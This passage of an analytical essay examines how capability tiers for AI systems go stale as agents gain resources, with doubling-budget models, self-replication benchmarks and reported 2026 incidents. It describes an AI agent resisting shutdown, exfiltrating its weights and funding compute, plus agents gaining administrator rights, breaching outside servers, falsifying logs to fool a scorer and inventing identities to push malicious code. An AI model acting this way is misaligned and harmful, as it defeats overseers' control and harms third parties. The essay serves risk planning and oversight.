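Bollinger and colleagues profile both a military supply system that never leaves its ministry and a "power-seeking agent" that escapes its developer and accumulates computing power, money and other resources until it causes significant harm. In their invented scenario, an AI company uses the agent for internal research. After a routine update, the agent starts trying to preserve itself and recognises that an upcoming evaluation may lead to its modification or shutdown. Over several weeks it submits requests for extra computing time that look legitimate and uses stolen credentials to copy its weights to outside servers. It later pays for more computing from cryptocurrency accounts, which it funds by reporting software flaws for rewards. When researchers try to isolate it, several outside copies are already running.

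In this profile, capability rises with computing power, so an agent with more resources becomes more capable, which helps it get more resources. Models got further on AISI's cyber range when they had larger token budgets, which is some evidence for part of this loop. But it doesn't show that the loop would sustain itself, because solving more tasks in a test isn't the same as earning or stealing enough to pay for the extra tokens.

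Bollinger and colleagues also say that an agent could acquire resources in hours, while human campaigns unfold over weeks or months. They give no measurements to support this, and the agent in their own scenario takes several weeks, perhaps because rapid requests would attract attention. The claim is best read as describing how fast software might act when nothing forces it to wait.

The agent could keep buying access to a commercial model instead of stealing its own weights. Bollinger and colleagues say this is currently possible under a pseudonym. They estimate that a highly active agent might produce 5 million output tokens a day, at a cost of around $75. A hobbyist could afford that, so such an agent would most need a steady supply of money or of other people's accounts.

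They also allow for mixed cases, in which a system that an institution has authorised begins to acquire outside resources without approval. The defence ministry's supply system has access to purchasing databases, so it wouldn't start from nothing. A grade based on its access inside the ministry would not account for any servers it bought outside.

### A budget that keeps doubling

RAND's budgets allow a rough calculation of how long a starting tier could last. Money is a sensible resource to start with. Zhang distinguishes infrastructure, which an attacker controls now, from money, which sets how much more it can acquire. But he takes the attacker's funds as given, while the worry here is that they grow.

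Suppose a system starts with $1,000 to spend, the OC1 ceiling, and its money doubles at a constant rate. It moves up a tier when it reaches the next ceiling, which takes about 3.3 doublings if that ceiling is ten times higher and about 6.6 if it is a hundred times higher. The two rates in the table are assumptions chosen to be far apart, and neither was measured in an AI system.

| Budget reached | Increase from the previous tier | Doublings needed | Total time if money doubles every two days | Total time if money doubles every two months |
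|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC2: $10,000 | 10 times | 3.3 | 6.6 days | 6.6 months |
| OC3: $1 million | 100 times | 6.6 | 20 days | 20 months |
| OC4: $10 million | 10 times | 3.3 | 27 days | 27 months |
| OC5: $1 billion | 100 times | 6.6 | 40 days | 40 months |

At the fast rate, the system reaches a crime syndicate's budget in less than three weeks. At the slow rate, it takes more than a year and a half, and the company will probably have replaced the system by then. Since nobody knows which rate is more accurate, a planner can't tell from the starting tier alone whether to worry.

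If a system has *B* dollars and its money doubles every *d* days, it reaches the next tier, which begins at *N* dollars, after *d* × log₂(*N* ÷ *B*) days. The coding agent has $5,000, so it is one doubling from the OC2 ceiling. It could get there in two days at the fast rate or two months at the slow one. Two systems in the same tier can therefore keep their grades for very different lengths of time, depending on how close each is to the next threshold.

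Suppose the company reviews the system every *R* days. The grade is correct just after a review, and it stays correct until the next review if the system can't reach the following tier before then. So *R* must be smaller than the time to the next tier, *d* × log₂(*N* ÷ *B*). If the company needs another *L* days to act on a review, *R* + *L* must be smaller than that time.

A system that starts with $1,000 and doubles its money every two days would outgrow its starting grade a few hours before a weekly review. If its money doubled every two months, a review every six months would be just frequent enough, as long as the company acted on the result within about two weeks. The coding agent would need a review at least every two days at the faster rate, and at least every two months at the slower one.

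The threshold also depends on how strictly the planner reads the scale. RAND tells readers to pick the closest category. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint between $1,000 and $10,000 is about $3,200, so the system with $1,000 is closer to OC2 after 3.3 days at the fast rate.

The model assumes smooth growth, but money can also arrive all at once. A stolen cloud account with $50,000 in it would multiply the first system's funds by 50 in one step, which an average growth rate wouldn't predict. Access tends to change in steps too. A system that can only read files either finds a way to get administrator rights or doesn't. The company should therefore apply the rule to each resource separately and schedule its reviews for whichever could change tier soonest. Access inside a network could change tier very soon. GPT-6.2 Astra typically solved Zero Energy in less than a day, though AISI had asked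 it to.

### Reasons the grade may last longer

Critics of this argument have several replies, and each makes the fast column of the table less likely without ruling it out.

One reply is that people would notice. An agent that gathers resources outside its company must leave traces such as cloud bills, payments and network traffic, and Bollinger and colleagues expect outsiders to find it more easily than a system that misuses access it already has. A system whose money doubled every two days would be taking in about $250,000 a day just before it reached $1 million, and theft on that scale would probably lead the victims to complain or their banks to investigate. At the slower rate the figure is about $8,300 a day, which is easier to hide but leaves far more time for reviews.

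However, the practitioners whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed thought detection would be considerably harder than it sounds, because a rogue agent's computing looks much like ordinary automated traffic. The paper rates the chance of spotting unexpected connections or copies as low with public sources alone, and as high only if regulators can see private records. The early steps are also the smallest, so an agent that goes from $1,000 to $10,000 might not stand out, even though under the rule that increase is enough to make its grade wrong.

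Another reply is that the company can take the resources back. If it withdraws its cloud credit and cancels its logins, the coding agent loses its money and its machine within minutes, and its grade falls below where it started. This works well for resources the company granted, since it has a list of them. It doesn't work for a server the agent rented under another name or an account it stole from a stranger, because only the provider or the account's owner can close those. Investigators also find it harder to connect an agent to the company that built it once the agent has its own infrastructure. So revocation is most reliable early on, before the agent has obtained anything the company doesn't know about.

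The best reason to distrust the bottom half of the table is that RAND's top two tiers depend on more than money. They also depend on a state's legal cover, infrastructure and long preparation, which a system with $10 million wouldn't automatically have and couldn't buy in 27 days. So the model can suggest when a system might reach OC4's budget, but that budget alone wouldn't make it an OC4 attacker. The model is more useful up to OC3, where a system can buy or rent much of what it needs, and where copies of a skilled AI model might do some of the work of ten professionals.

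Finally, the growth may never start. A system that pays its own costs of $75 a day uses up $1,000 in about 13 days. To double its money in two months, it needs to earn about $92 a day, which is $17 more than its costs. If it earned only $50 a day, it would be bankrupt after 40 days. The company's own agents don't have this problem, since the company pays for their computing, but for an independent system the first few doublings may be the hardest. Such a system could also cut its costs. According to Bollinger and colleagues, an agent that was publishing an iPhone app for a research project reorganised its own work partway through and reduced its costs by a factor of ten, without anyone asking it to. With the same saving, the independent system's $1,000 would last more than four months.

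An ability to grow is also different from a tendency to do so, and most systems may never try to obtain more than they were given. Sharkey and colleagues call what a system tends to do its propensity. They think propensity is harder to test than capability, because one example is enough to show that a system can do something, while its tendencies only appear across a representative range of situations. Bollinger and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that current systems hadn't fully demonstrated the abilities a power-seeking agent would need, but they judged that the gap was closing quickly.

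This last reply supports a low estimate of the risk, but it doesn't show that the starting grade remains valid. A planner who says that a system won't grow is forecasting its behaviour, and that forecast needs its own evidence, which a record of the system's accounts on the first day doesn't provide.

### Human attackers change tier as well

The objection so far also applies to human attackers. A criminal who can't break into a company can buy a working login from a specialist broker. Ransomware gangs rent out their software for a share of the ransom, so a small group can attack with tools it couldn't have written. Some equipment is cheap, and RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

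Human groups can also gain ability from other people's research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that some techniques for improving a finished AI model are relatively cheap and simple, so a small team, or even one person, could use a stolen technique to get much more out of a publicly available model. That could make the team more capable without any change in its headcount or budget.

Leaked government tools produce bigger jumps. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, a Windows exploit that the US National Security Agency had developed. That June, the NotPetya malware used it to spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military for NotPetya, so it is a poor example of a weak group becoming a strong one. But the leak gave the same exploit to every criminal who wanted it. The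 exploit was already losing value, because Microsoft had issued a fix in March that protected the companies that installed it.

Because RAND grades operations, a group can even change tier without obtaining anything new. A gang could do so by concentrating its existing people and money on one victim, and no outsider could see it make that decision.

RAND's method also assumes that attackers will gain access and capabilities during an operation. Its list of attack vectors includes expanding illegitimate access, for example by escalating from an ordinary account to a more powerful one. Each OC2 attack score therefore describes what someone who starts with $10,000 and no access to the target can probably achieve. This is a fair defence of starting grades, because a grade can stay accurate through considerable change if it comes with a forecast of what the attacker will gain. The forecast works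 for human attackers because decades of cases show roughly how far such groups get. But the record for AI systems is short, and the models change from one case to the next.

### What is different about an AI system

If human groups also outgrow their tiers, the rule about reviews applies to them too. Their grades probably last longer than those of AI systems, which can work faster, be copied and have more of their resources change at once.

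Speed matters more across a sequence of steps than within any single step. A human attacker who buys a login gets access about as quickly as an AI system would. But a gang then has to decide what to do with it, find someone with the right skills, agree on a share of the proceeds and wait until people are awake. An AI system can begin the next step as soon as it finishes the last. If an attack takes ten steps of an hour each and a gang loses two days between steps, the gang needs nearly three weeks, while the system needs ten hours. A system trying to avoid notice may also have to wait, which would narrow the difference.

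An AI system can turn new resources into labour faster than a gang can. A gang that receives $1 million can't recruit ten experienced colleagues by the evening, but a system with access to more computing can start more copies of itself within minutes. This makes the feedback that Bollinger and colleagues describe more plausible for software than for a gang, though they haven't shown that it happens.

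The copies can also work on different resources in parallel. In a gang of ten, the member negotiating for a login isn't writing malware or laundering money at the same time. If the research agent misused its 200 copies, it could set 50 each to look for passwords, software flaws and free computing, and 50 to write persuasive messages to staff. A planner who tracks only the agent's money would see no change while its access rose by two levels.

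Improving defences takes much longer than this. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise organisations that may one day need the two highest levels of protection to plan now for physical infrastructure, staff vetting and supply-chain checks, because full protection might be years away. A company that learns in a review that its system has moved up a tier can't raise its defences to match within days. In practice it has to reduce the resources the system can use while most of them are still ones the company granted.

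The company chose the system's starting position and can compare the present position with it, whereas police rarely know what a gang had on the day it formed. Unlike gang members, copies of one model may also all depend on the same commercial provider, which can stop them all by closing their accounts if it can identify those accounts. The provider can't stop them all if even one copy has obtained the weights and a computer powerful enough to run them.

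## What tests and incidents show about resources gained after the start

The doubling rates in the last section were assumptions. Several tests and incident reports from 2025 and 2026 show what resources AI systems gained while running. For each one, a planner needs to know what the system had at the start and at the end, who supplied the difference, and how long it took.

### Tests of self-copying

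*SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on five tasks in copying themselves and staying active. The tasks were to copy the agent's own program into the current folder, start a new process, keep a process running in the background after the main one ended, schedule a regular relaunch, and copy the program to a neighbouring container (a sealed-off virtual computer). The models passed 26 of the 40 combinations of model and task, and three models passed all five tasks.

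The overall scores are a poor guide to these abilities. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed all five tasks but came last, with 7.58 out of 100, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed two and tied for first with 52.76. Each task's score depends on speed and thrift as well as success, and a failed task can still earn up to half marks. The overall score is the geometric mean of the five task scores, so one very low result can pull it down sharply. Four tasks at 50 and one at 0.01 would give about 9.

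None of the models gained any resources. The testers owned both containers, and each was limited to about 1 GB of disk space, far too little for the weights of a large model, so the copies were of the program that calls the model. Raizada and colleagues rate replication and persistence on scales up to 5, but no task goes beyond level 2, so the results can't show where the models would have stopped. They consider acquiring money and computing power central to the higher levels of persistence, but left both out because they are hard to simulate.

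RepliBench, which AISI (the UK's AI Security Institute) published the same year, covered that gap. It separately tested the parts of self-replication: obtaining resources such as money, copying model weights out, installing a copy on new machines and keeping it running. The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 per cent on 15 of 20 groups of tasks with ten attempts at each. Models could rent cloud machines, but they struggled to pass the identity checks that financial services require and to set up copies that would keep running. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is much weaker than the models in the 2026 incidents, so these scores are best read as a minimum.

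### An agent that cut its own costs

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer real-world task. In the first CRUX trial, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 had to write a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The researchers gave it a virtual Mac with administrator rights and accounts with Apple, GitHub and Gmail. The agent built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes, for $25. Apple took ten days to approve the app, and checking on the review cost roughly another $975.

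The agent made the tenfold saving mentioned in the last section partway through the wait, when it handed the status checks to helper agents and began keeping shorter notes. Its running cost fell from $35 an hour to $3. If it ran around the clock at just those two rates, it spent about eight hours at the higher one.

At $35 an hour, $1,000 lasts 29 hours, and at $3 it lasts two weeks. In Zhang's profile, the lower rate would move the agent from tier 2 to tier 3 for time while its money stayed the same. A second saving of that size is unlikely, because the agent was probably removing waste that its designers had left in. Kapoor and colleagues think changes to the software around the model could also have cut the cost by an order of magnitude.

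The agent sometimes failed to use resources it had. It lost track of the credentials for the Apple account and had to ask for help, although a working key was still on its machine. During that time, a grade based on its permissions would have been too high.

The agent invented a phone number for Apple's form, and Apple approved the app anyway. But people had opened the accounts beforehand, so the trial doesn't show whether the agent could have passed the identity checks that stopped earlier models. The trial was also a single run, and the agent knew it was a test.

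### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a set of difficult hacking puzzles. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), each agent was meant to start in its own sandbox, with no internet access and no way to contact the others, but could install software through a package service that OpenAI hosted. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran them without some of the safeguards in its public products. The main model involved was a research prototype that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and GPT-5.6 Sol had a smaller part.

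Two months earlier, during training, other agents had started from a similar position and gained more resources. On 12 May, one left a note on the package service asking for a missing file, and others soon began to use the service as a message board. They didn't need to break in, because OpenAI had given them a shared login, according to its technical report (OpenAI, 2026). By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run made themselves administrators of the package service.

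OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July, cancelled the agents' logins and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the message board. When tests resumed on 7 July, the agents were nominally back at their starting position, but by the end of 8 July they had regained internet access and built a new board. OpenAI notes that the research model had been in training while the earlier board existed. The clean-up had probably removed what the earlier agents had gained, but not what the model had learned.

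On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face logins that their owners had left exposed online. On 11 July, agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and a day later they had the equivalent of administrator rights over at least one cluster of machines. In total, they ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI let METR investigate the main week of the attack with help from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the new message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents. If that means at least 20,000, no more than about 6 per cent of them used the board. Of 533 agents that had been on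 the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 per cent took part.

The agents divided up the work: some searched for logins, others looked for weaknesses, and one gave out about a tenth of all assignments. METR judges that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even in a very long run. The group got that far partly because some agents put their own tasks at risk for it. Agents acting as recruiters looked for others with little budget left and pressed them to run experiments that could crash their machines. Limiting each agent's budget therefore didn't limit how much the group could use on one problem, so the group needed a single grade, as Irregular's two writing agents did.

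Much of this effort was wasted, because the agents often got in one another's way and many already had the answers to their puzzles. These agents kept going because they believed the scorer would also check how they had found the answers, but OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. OpenAI also found that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and collected access and credentials that might be useful to the group. A planner therefore can't assume a system will gather only the resources its task requires.

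OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings that the agents had gained resources since the start, Axios reports in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An internal team saw the message board and the internet access in late May. On 27 June, one day after agents became administrators, a monitoring alert led staff to the ExploitGym run, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents kept their administrator rights for eight more days. In July, the agents were back on the internet for eleven days before an alert led OpenAI to stop them. By then they had also become administrators of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

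METR's account has limits. Its team spent six days at OpenAI, examined a period that OpenAI chose, and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained records that the agents under study had falsified, apparently as small tests of ways to fool the automated scorer. Anyone who regrades a system from its own logs has to allow for such falsification.

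### An internet connection nobody had planned

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) identifies the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. They were solving capture-the-flag puzzles in an environment run by Irregular, and a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left it connected to the internet. According to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, all three models wrongly assumed they were still inside a simulation.

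In this case the starting grade was wrong before the models did anything. A planner working from the intended design would have recorded a system with no route to the outside world. People had accidentally provided one, and the models used that route to get into other organisations' systems. The earliest case dates from April, and Anthropic found all three by 24 July, so the mistake went unnoticed for about three months.

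Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) quotes Anthropic's figure of 141,006 reviewed runs that could have given Claude internet access. Six were affected, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's commentary, *What Anthropic's July 30 evaluation review adds for organizations deploying AI agents*. That is about one run in 23,500. This rate is more informative than most because Anthropic reviewed a whole class of runs instead of waiting for an alarm. But it includes runs in which Claude never went online, so the rate among runs in which it did would be higher.

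### Accounts left for the next agent

AISI had a similar incident a few days later, although it had connected its agents to the internet on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cyber range test by seven models, with the developers' cyber filters switched off. In 10 of those runs (8 per cent), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (3 per cent). The other five models took none.

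In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project on GitHub. It invented several people who vouched for the code, but a human maintainer rejected it. The incident lasted 34.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests*.

The agent gained some accounts. It left public messages explaining to other agents working on the same challenge how to reuse the accounts, and later agents found and used them. These later agents therefore started with more than AISI had given them. A deployment ends with its run, but the accounts stayed open, so a record of what AISI had granted would have been out of date before the next run began.

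Neither RAND's scale nor Zhang's would have captured this gain, because neither has a column for identities, and a free account on a public website is in Zhang's lowest tier for infrastructure. Yet the agent was using false identities to try to get its code into software that other people run.

AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the first of these actions, and ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. It found no evidence of real-world harm, and no agent had tried to break out of its sandbox. In some runs, a badly written prompt had led the agent to believe the task had no permitted solution. AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that its targets were real. It planned to have METR review the incident independently.

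### Start and end compared

The table gives OpenAI's agents three rows because their position changed in three stages.

| Case | Position at the start | Position at the end | Who supplied the difference | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOCK tests | One container with little memory and disk | At most, a copy of the agent's program in a second container | The testers, who owned both containers | One short task each |
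| CRUX trial | Virtual Mac, accounts with Apple, GitHub and Gmail | Same accounts, a published app, and a running cost of $3 an hour instead of $35 | The agent made the saving; the researchers supplied the rest | Ten days |
| OpenAI agents, May to early July | Separate sandboxes, shared login to a package service | Message board, internet access, administrator rights over the package service | The agents, using OpenAI's own service | 45 days from the first note to administrator rights |
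| OpenAI agents, attack on Hugging Face | Separate sandboxes again, after OpenAI's clean-up | Code running on 41 Hugging Face servers, control of a cluster, four private repositories | The agents, using logins that strangers had exposed | Four days from internet access to the cluster |
| OpenAI agents, 13 to 19 July | Administrator rights over the rebuilt package service | Administrator rights over an OpenAI research cluster | The agents | Six days |
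| Anthropic's tests | A test environment intended to be offline | Access to the systems of three organisations | People left the connection open; the models did the rest | First case in April, all found by 24 July |
| AISI's tests | Open internet, cyber filters off | Several false identities, and accounts that later runs reused | The agents | 34.5 hours in the most serious case |

None of the agents is known to have ended up with its own money or with computing power that nobody else could take back. OpenAI's timeline lists 16 events, none of which is a theft of money or the copying of a model's weights. The agents did collect cloud credentials from Hugging Face. They also used a sandbox that a stranger had rented from the cloud company Modal, but the sandbox's owner could have closed it at any time.

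The agents themselves always ran on OpenAI's computers, so the attack depended on those runs continuing. Early on 12 July, a large share of the runs ended at once, including all the main coordinators METR had identified, and the attack lost much of its momentum. METR doesn't know why the runs ended. The agents had also found little at Hugging Face that helped them with the scorer.

Most of the gains were short-lived. The first message board lasted longest, at about seven and a half weeks. Administrator rights over the original package service lasted nine days, and the agents could run code on Hugging Face's servers for about two days before the company cut them off.

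In June, Bollinger and colleagues described a gap between current systems and their power-seeking agent, and the July incidents narrowed it. Agents reached outside networks, collected credentials and coordinated, but they didn't pay for their own computing or move themselves onto other machines. The Hugging Face attack was not a loss of control in the sense used here, because OpenAI could stop the agents once it knew what they were doing, though this took eleven days.

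### How often the starting grade would have failed

About 1 run in 12 went out of bounds at AISI, compared with 1 in 23,500 at Anthropic. Much of the difference arises because AISI included failed attempts, while Anthropic counted only successful access to real systems. AISI also used hard tasks and an open connection in every run.

None of these rates applies to ordinary use. OpenAI and AISI had removed safeguards that protect their customers or the public, and some of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym has 898 puzzles, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI claims that its production guardrails would have flagged the attack as unsafe. But the tests were short, and a system like the research agent, which runs for eight months, would have far more time to gain resources.

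The published cases are also a selected sample. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. Companies write long reports about their worst cases, which makes large gains look more common than they are. But an outage, unusual account activity and suspicious traffic exposed the agents at OpenAI and AISI, so a system that gained access quietly is less likely to appear in any report.

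The five cases are the SOCK tests, the CRUX trial and the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI. None would have changed tier on a single ladder that followed RAND's budget ceilings.

If the tiers also counted access and cooperation, the systems at OpenAI and Anthropic would have moved up. Both started below OC1 in practice, because all of RAND's attackers can get online and an agent in a sealed sandbox can't. Gaining an internet connection would have raised them to OC1. OpenAI's agents would then have reached OC3, where RAND places insiders with significant access, because they became administrators of the company's own package service. The break-in at Hugging Face counts for less, because RAND's tiers already assume that outside attackers will gain access as they go.

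Separate ratings would have changed in three of the five cases. The systems at OpenAI and Anthropic gained access, and the CRUX agent could run for longer on the same budget. The accounts at AISI would still have gone unrecorded, and nothing changed in the SOCK tests. Two in five and three in five aren't estimates of how often grades fail, since three of the cases are known only because something went wrong.

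The separate ratings would also have shown the change sooner. OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July, and its agents were online the next day. A weekly review of their access would have come on 14 July, a day after Hugging Face cut them off.

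## Ways to keep a grade valid when resources change

A weekly review would have missed the resources OpenAI's agents gained. Besides reviewing more often, a planner can grade a system by the most resources it might come to hold, regrade it after particular events, add a second grade for the resources it could reach, or grade each deployment instead of the system. Each of these four methods involves trade-offs and fails in some cases.

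This section uses one example throughout. A company deploys a coding agent for twelve weeks with a shell, permission to change one private repository, and no money. On the ninth day, an engineer who is tired of setting up test servers gives it a login to the company's cloud account, with a spending limit of $5,000 a month. He copies the settings from his own login, which unintentionally lets the agent create new logins too. The company knows that the agent's budget has gone from nothing to the OC2 range, but not that its access has risen from write to grant on the five-level access scale.

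### Planning for the most a system could hold

Governments have a similar problem with nuclear sites, because they can't know what resources a future attacker will have. They can deal with it by writing a design basis threat, which describes the intentions and capabilities of the adversaries that a site must withstand. *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*, a 2021 guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes the procedure. Officials start from intelligence on all credible adversaries and drop those that couldn't cause unacceptable radiological harm. They group the rest into types, adjust the result for caution and cost, and tailor it to the site. The operator then designs defences to match. The state takes the main responsibility for threats above the stated maximum, because the operator may lack the means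 to respond.

The guide's model threat is closer to a resource profile than to a tier. It has separate entries for the number of attackers, their funding ("low" or "high"), tactics, weapons, computer skills and persistence. It also has entries for help from active or passive insiders, and the guide tells officials to consider insiders working with outsiders.

Two of the IAEA's rules would have changed the plans for the tests described earlier. The guide was written for human attackers, so applying it to AI systems is an extension. Under the first rule, officials should not exclude an adversary because existing defences would stop it, since an operator might later remove a defence that the stated threat gave it no reason to keep. Under the second, they should be careful about excluding a capable adversary that seems to lack a motive. OpenAI and Anthropic both relied on test environments that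 they believed were sealed. A planner following the first rule would have disregarded the seal and prepared for agents with an internet connection.

The grader can't ignore every restriction, though. A human attacker has resources of their own, while an AI system starts with only what its operator allows. If she ignored all restrictions, the chat assistant and the research agent would have the same ceiling. A workable compromise is to ignore barriers, such as a firewall, but treat missing resources, such as a payment account, as limits. An agent could still steal a payment account, but it would have to get past the barriers and then find one.

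The IAEA also warns against simply adding together the most extreme traits of different adversaries. The combination should be realistic. Past cases show which resources human attackers have together, but an operator can give an AI system almost any combination, as the three deployments of one model showed. The rule therefore helps planners much less with AI systems.

A ceiling is expensive because the company pays for protection against resources that most of its systems will never have. The IAEA notes that a design basis threat takes more money and expertise from both regulator and operator than a fixed list of required measures, and that the list may be enough where the possible harm is smaller. A ceiling as high as a state's operation costs even more. For design know-how, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect protection at that level to require isolated facilities and restrictions on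 remote work and travel. But the IAEA points out that building strong protection into a new site may be cheaper than upgrading it later. This is the best argument for ceilings, since a company that regrades a system cannot build an isolated facility in a week.

Ceilings also go out of date. The IAEA gives 12 to 18 months as an example of a review period. At the recent doubling time of 4.2 months, the time horizon of the best available model would grow about sevenfold in 12 months and nearly twentyfold in 18. A company that reviewed its ceilings this rarely would need a very large margin.

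For the coding agent, the planner would look at what the company's rules allow. If any engineer may approve $10,000 of cloud credit, she plans for an agent with $10,000 and a cloud login from the first day, and keeps the test servers in a different account from the live website. The grade then stays valid when the engineer gives the agent $5,000, but not when the agent gains the right to create logins, because that exceeds what she planned for. She may not find out that the agent has this right, since a company that relies on a planned maximum has less reason to check what each system actually has.

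### Regrading after particular events

A company can instead keep a realistic grade and list the events that cancel it. The IAEA uses such a list alongside its regular reviews. The list includes an incident anywhere that changes the perceived threat, a change in the facility or its materials, and a request from an operator or a government body. A review needn't lead to a revision, which makes it easier to hold a review when in doubt.

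The table adapts the idea to an AI agent. The responses are illustrations, and a company would choose its own.

| Event | Who would normally see it | Response decided in advance |
|---|---|---|
| A new tool or login | The engineer who grants it | Block its use until a second person has checked everything it allows |
| A larger budget | Whoever runs the cloud accounts | Regrade if the total increase since the last grade passes a set amount |
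| A different model | The team that runs the agent | Repeat the tests behind the old grade |
| A link to another agent | Possibly nobody | Grade the two as one system |
| An unexplained connection or account | Security staff, if an alert goes off | Stop the agent, then investigate |

The budget rule has to count the total increase, because ten increases of $900 would each fall below a $1,000 trigger but together add $9,000 to an agent's budget.

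Anthropic (2025) used a rule of this kind for model changes. Its pilot report on sabotage risk focused on Claude Opus 4, and a closing section gave the conditions under which the analysis would also cover a later model. Claude Opus 4.1 met them. Such conditions save work because only models that don't meet them need a new assessment.

The company needs to decide its responses beforehand because it has to act on a review before the system reaches the next tier. The IAEA recommends defining elevated threat levels in advance, each with extra measures that operators know they must take. For an AI agent, such measures could cut the time to act from days to minutes. They also leave less to the judgement of on-call staff. The on-call staff for OpenAI's run in June saw no need to stop it.

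Most of the expense is staff time. If a company runs 300 agents and each has three listed events a week, that makes 900 reviews a week. At ten minutes each, they take 150 hours, or almost four full-time jobs. A company that can't spare the staff will probably raise the thresholds for review or approve requests without reading them.

Whether the coding agent gets a review depends on how the engineer hands over the login. If he creates it through the company's cloud console, the console can open a review, and a colleague will probably notice that the login can create further logins. If he pastes his own password into the agent's instructions, or the agent finds an old password in the repository, no listed event has occurred. Event-based regrading therefore works well for changes the operator makes but badly for changes the system makes, which caused most of the trouble in 2026.

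### One grade for the start and one for what is within reach

A third approach is to record two grades, one for the system's starting position and one for its reachable capability, limited to what it could obtain before the company finishes its next review and acts on it. The coding agent's grade might be "write, could reach administer within nine days".

The starting grade needs a list of the system's accounts, budgets and permissions, and someone has to check that the list is accurate. Anthropic's tests were supposed to be offline, but the test environment had internet access. An engineer who tried to open a web page from inside it would have found the mistake in a few minutes.

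The reachable grade takes much more evidence. Testers would give the same model the same starting position in a copy of the company's network and instruct it to obtain as much as it could before time ran out. The test would have to include staff for the model to persuade, the kinds of passwords people leave lying around, and as many copies of the agent as the company runs. An agent that fails to obtain something in the test might still obtain it in practice, so the planner should add a margin. The IAEA similarly tells officials to consider credible capabilities that no adversary has yet demonstrated.

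The computing for such a test is cheap, about $2,000 for twelve runs at the price of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against Zero Energy. Building a realistic copy of the network costs far more, and the testers would have to repeat the runs whenever the model or the starting position changed. Most companies could not test every agent this way, but they could test the few with the most access.

Suppose the coding agent finds an old administrator password in the repository's history in 4 of 20 test runs. The company can delete and cancel the password, which lowers the reachable grade without taking away anything the agent needs. This approach shows what needs fixing more directly than any other. On the ninth day the starting grade changes to "grant access", and the reachable grade can't go any higher on that scale.

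That last result also shows that the company will learn nothing by comparing agents' reachable grades if models become good enough to reach administrator rights from almost any position, because every agent will get the same grade. A test with only one copy of an agent can also set the grade too low, because several copies may get further together than one could alone, as OpenAI's agents probably did.

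### Grading the deployment

All of these methods grade an AI system, but the same model may be running in many places. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, proposes starting from the place instead. It argues that policymakers can't yet base rules on a system's abilities and tendencies, because researchers don't agree on which ones could lead to loss of control, or at what level. An operator can act immediately on three other things: the system's affordances, its deployment context (what it is for and where it runs) and its permissions (the actions it has authority to take with its affordances). For example, a system may be able to open and read a social media site without having permission to post.

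A context is high-stakes if a malfunction could have severe effects and the situation is too complex or too fast for people to stop those effects from spreading. Stix and colleagues suggest critical infrastructure, the military and AI research as likely examples, but what a system is used for matters as much as where it is used. A system that helps an army choose targets is in a high-stakes context, while one that transcribes the army's old documents is not.

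The operator then goes through each affordance and permission, considers whether the task requires it and what else it would allow, and removes or narrows it where possible. In the report's worked example, an assistant that manages someone's email loses internet access, because the user can supply what it needs, and the right to delete messages, because archiving is enough. It sees the calendar only as free or busy time, and it can attach files only from one folder or with the user's approval.

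Stix and colleagues give cloud account creation and credential management as an example of an affordance that would let a system allocate resources to itself or raise its own privileges. The engineer handed over this affordance on the ninth day. The checklist also covers whether a new affordance or permission would itself make the context high-stakes, as it would here if the cloud account also ran a hospital's booking system. The procedure would therefore have caught the mistake if someone had repeated it on the ninth day. Stix and colleagues recommend repeating it at set intervals and whenever the risk changes, so in practice this approach also relies on noticing events.

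They designed the framework to reduce risk, and using it to grade deployments is an extension. A simple version would combine their two kinds of context with the access scale, so that the coding agent moves from "ordinary, write" to "ordinary, grant access". This is the easiest of the four approaches to start, because it uses records the company should have anyway. The larger drawback is that systems with less access are less useful. Stix and colleagues expect growing commercial and strategic pressure to grant more access.

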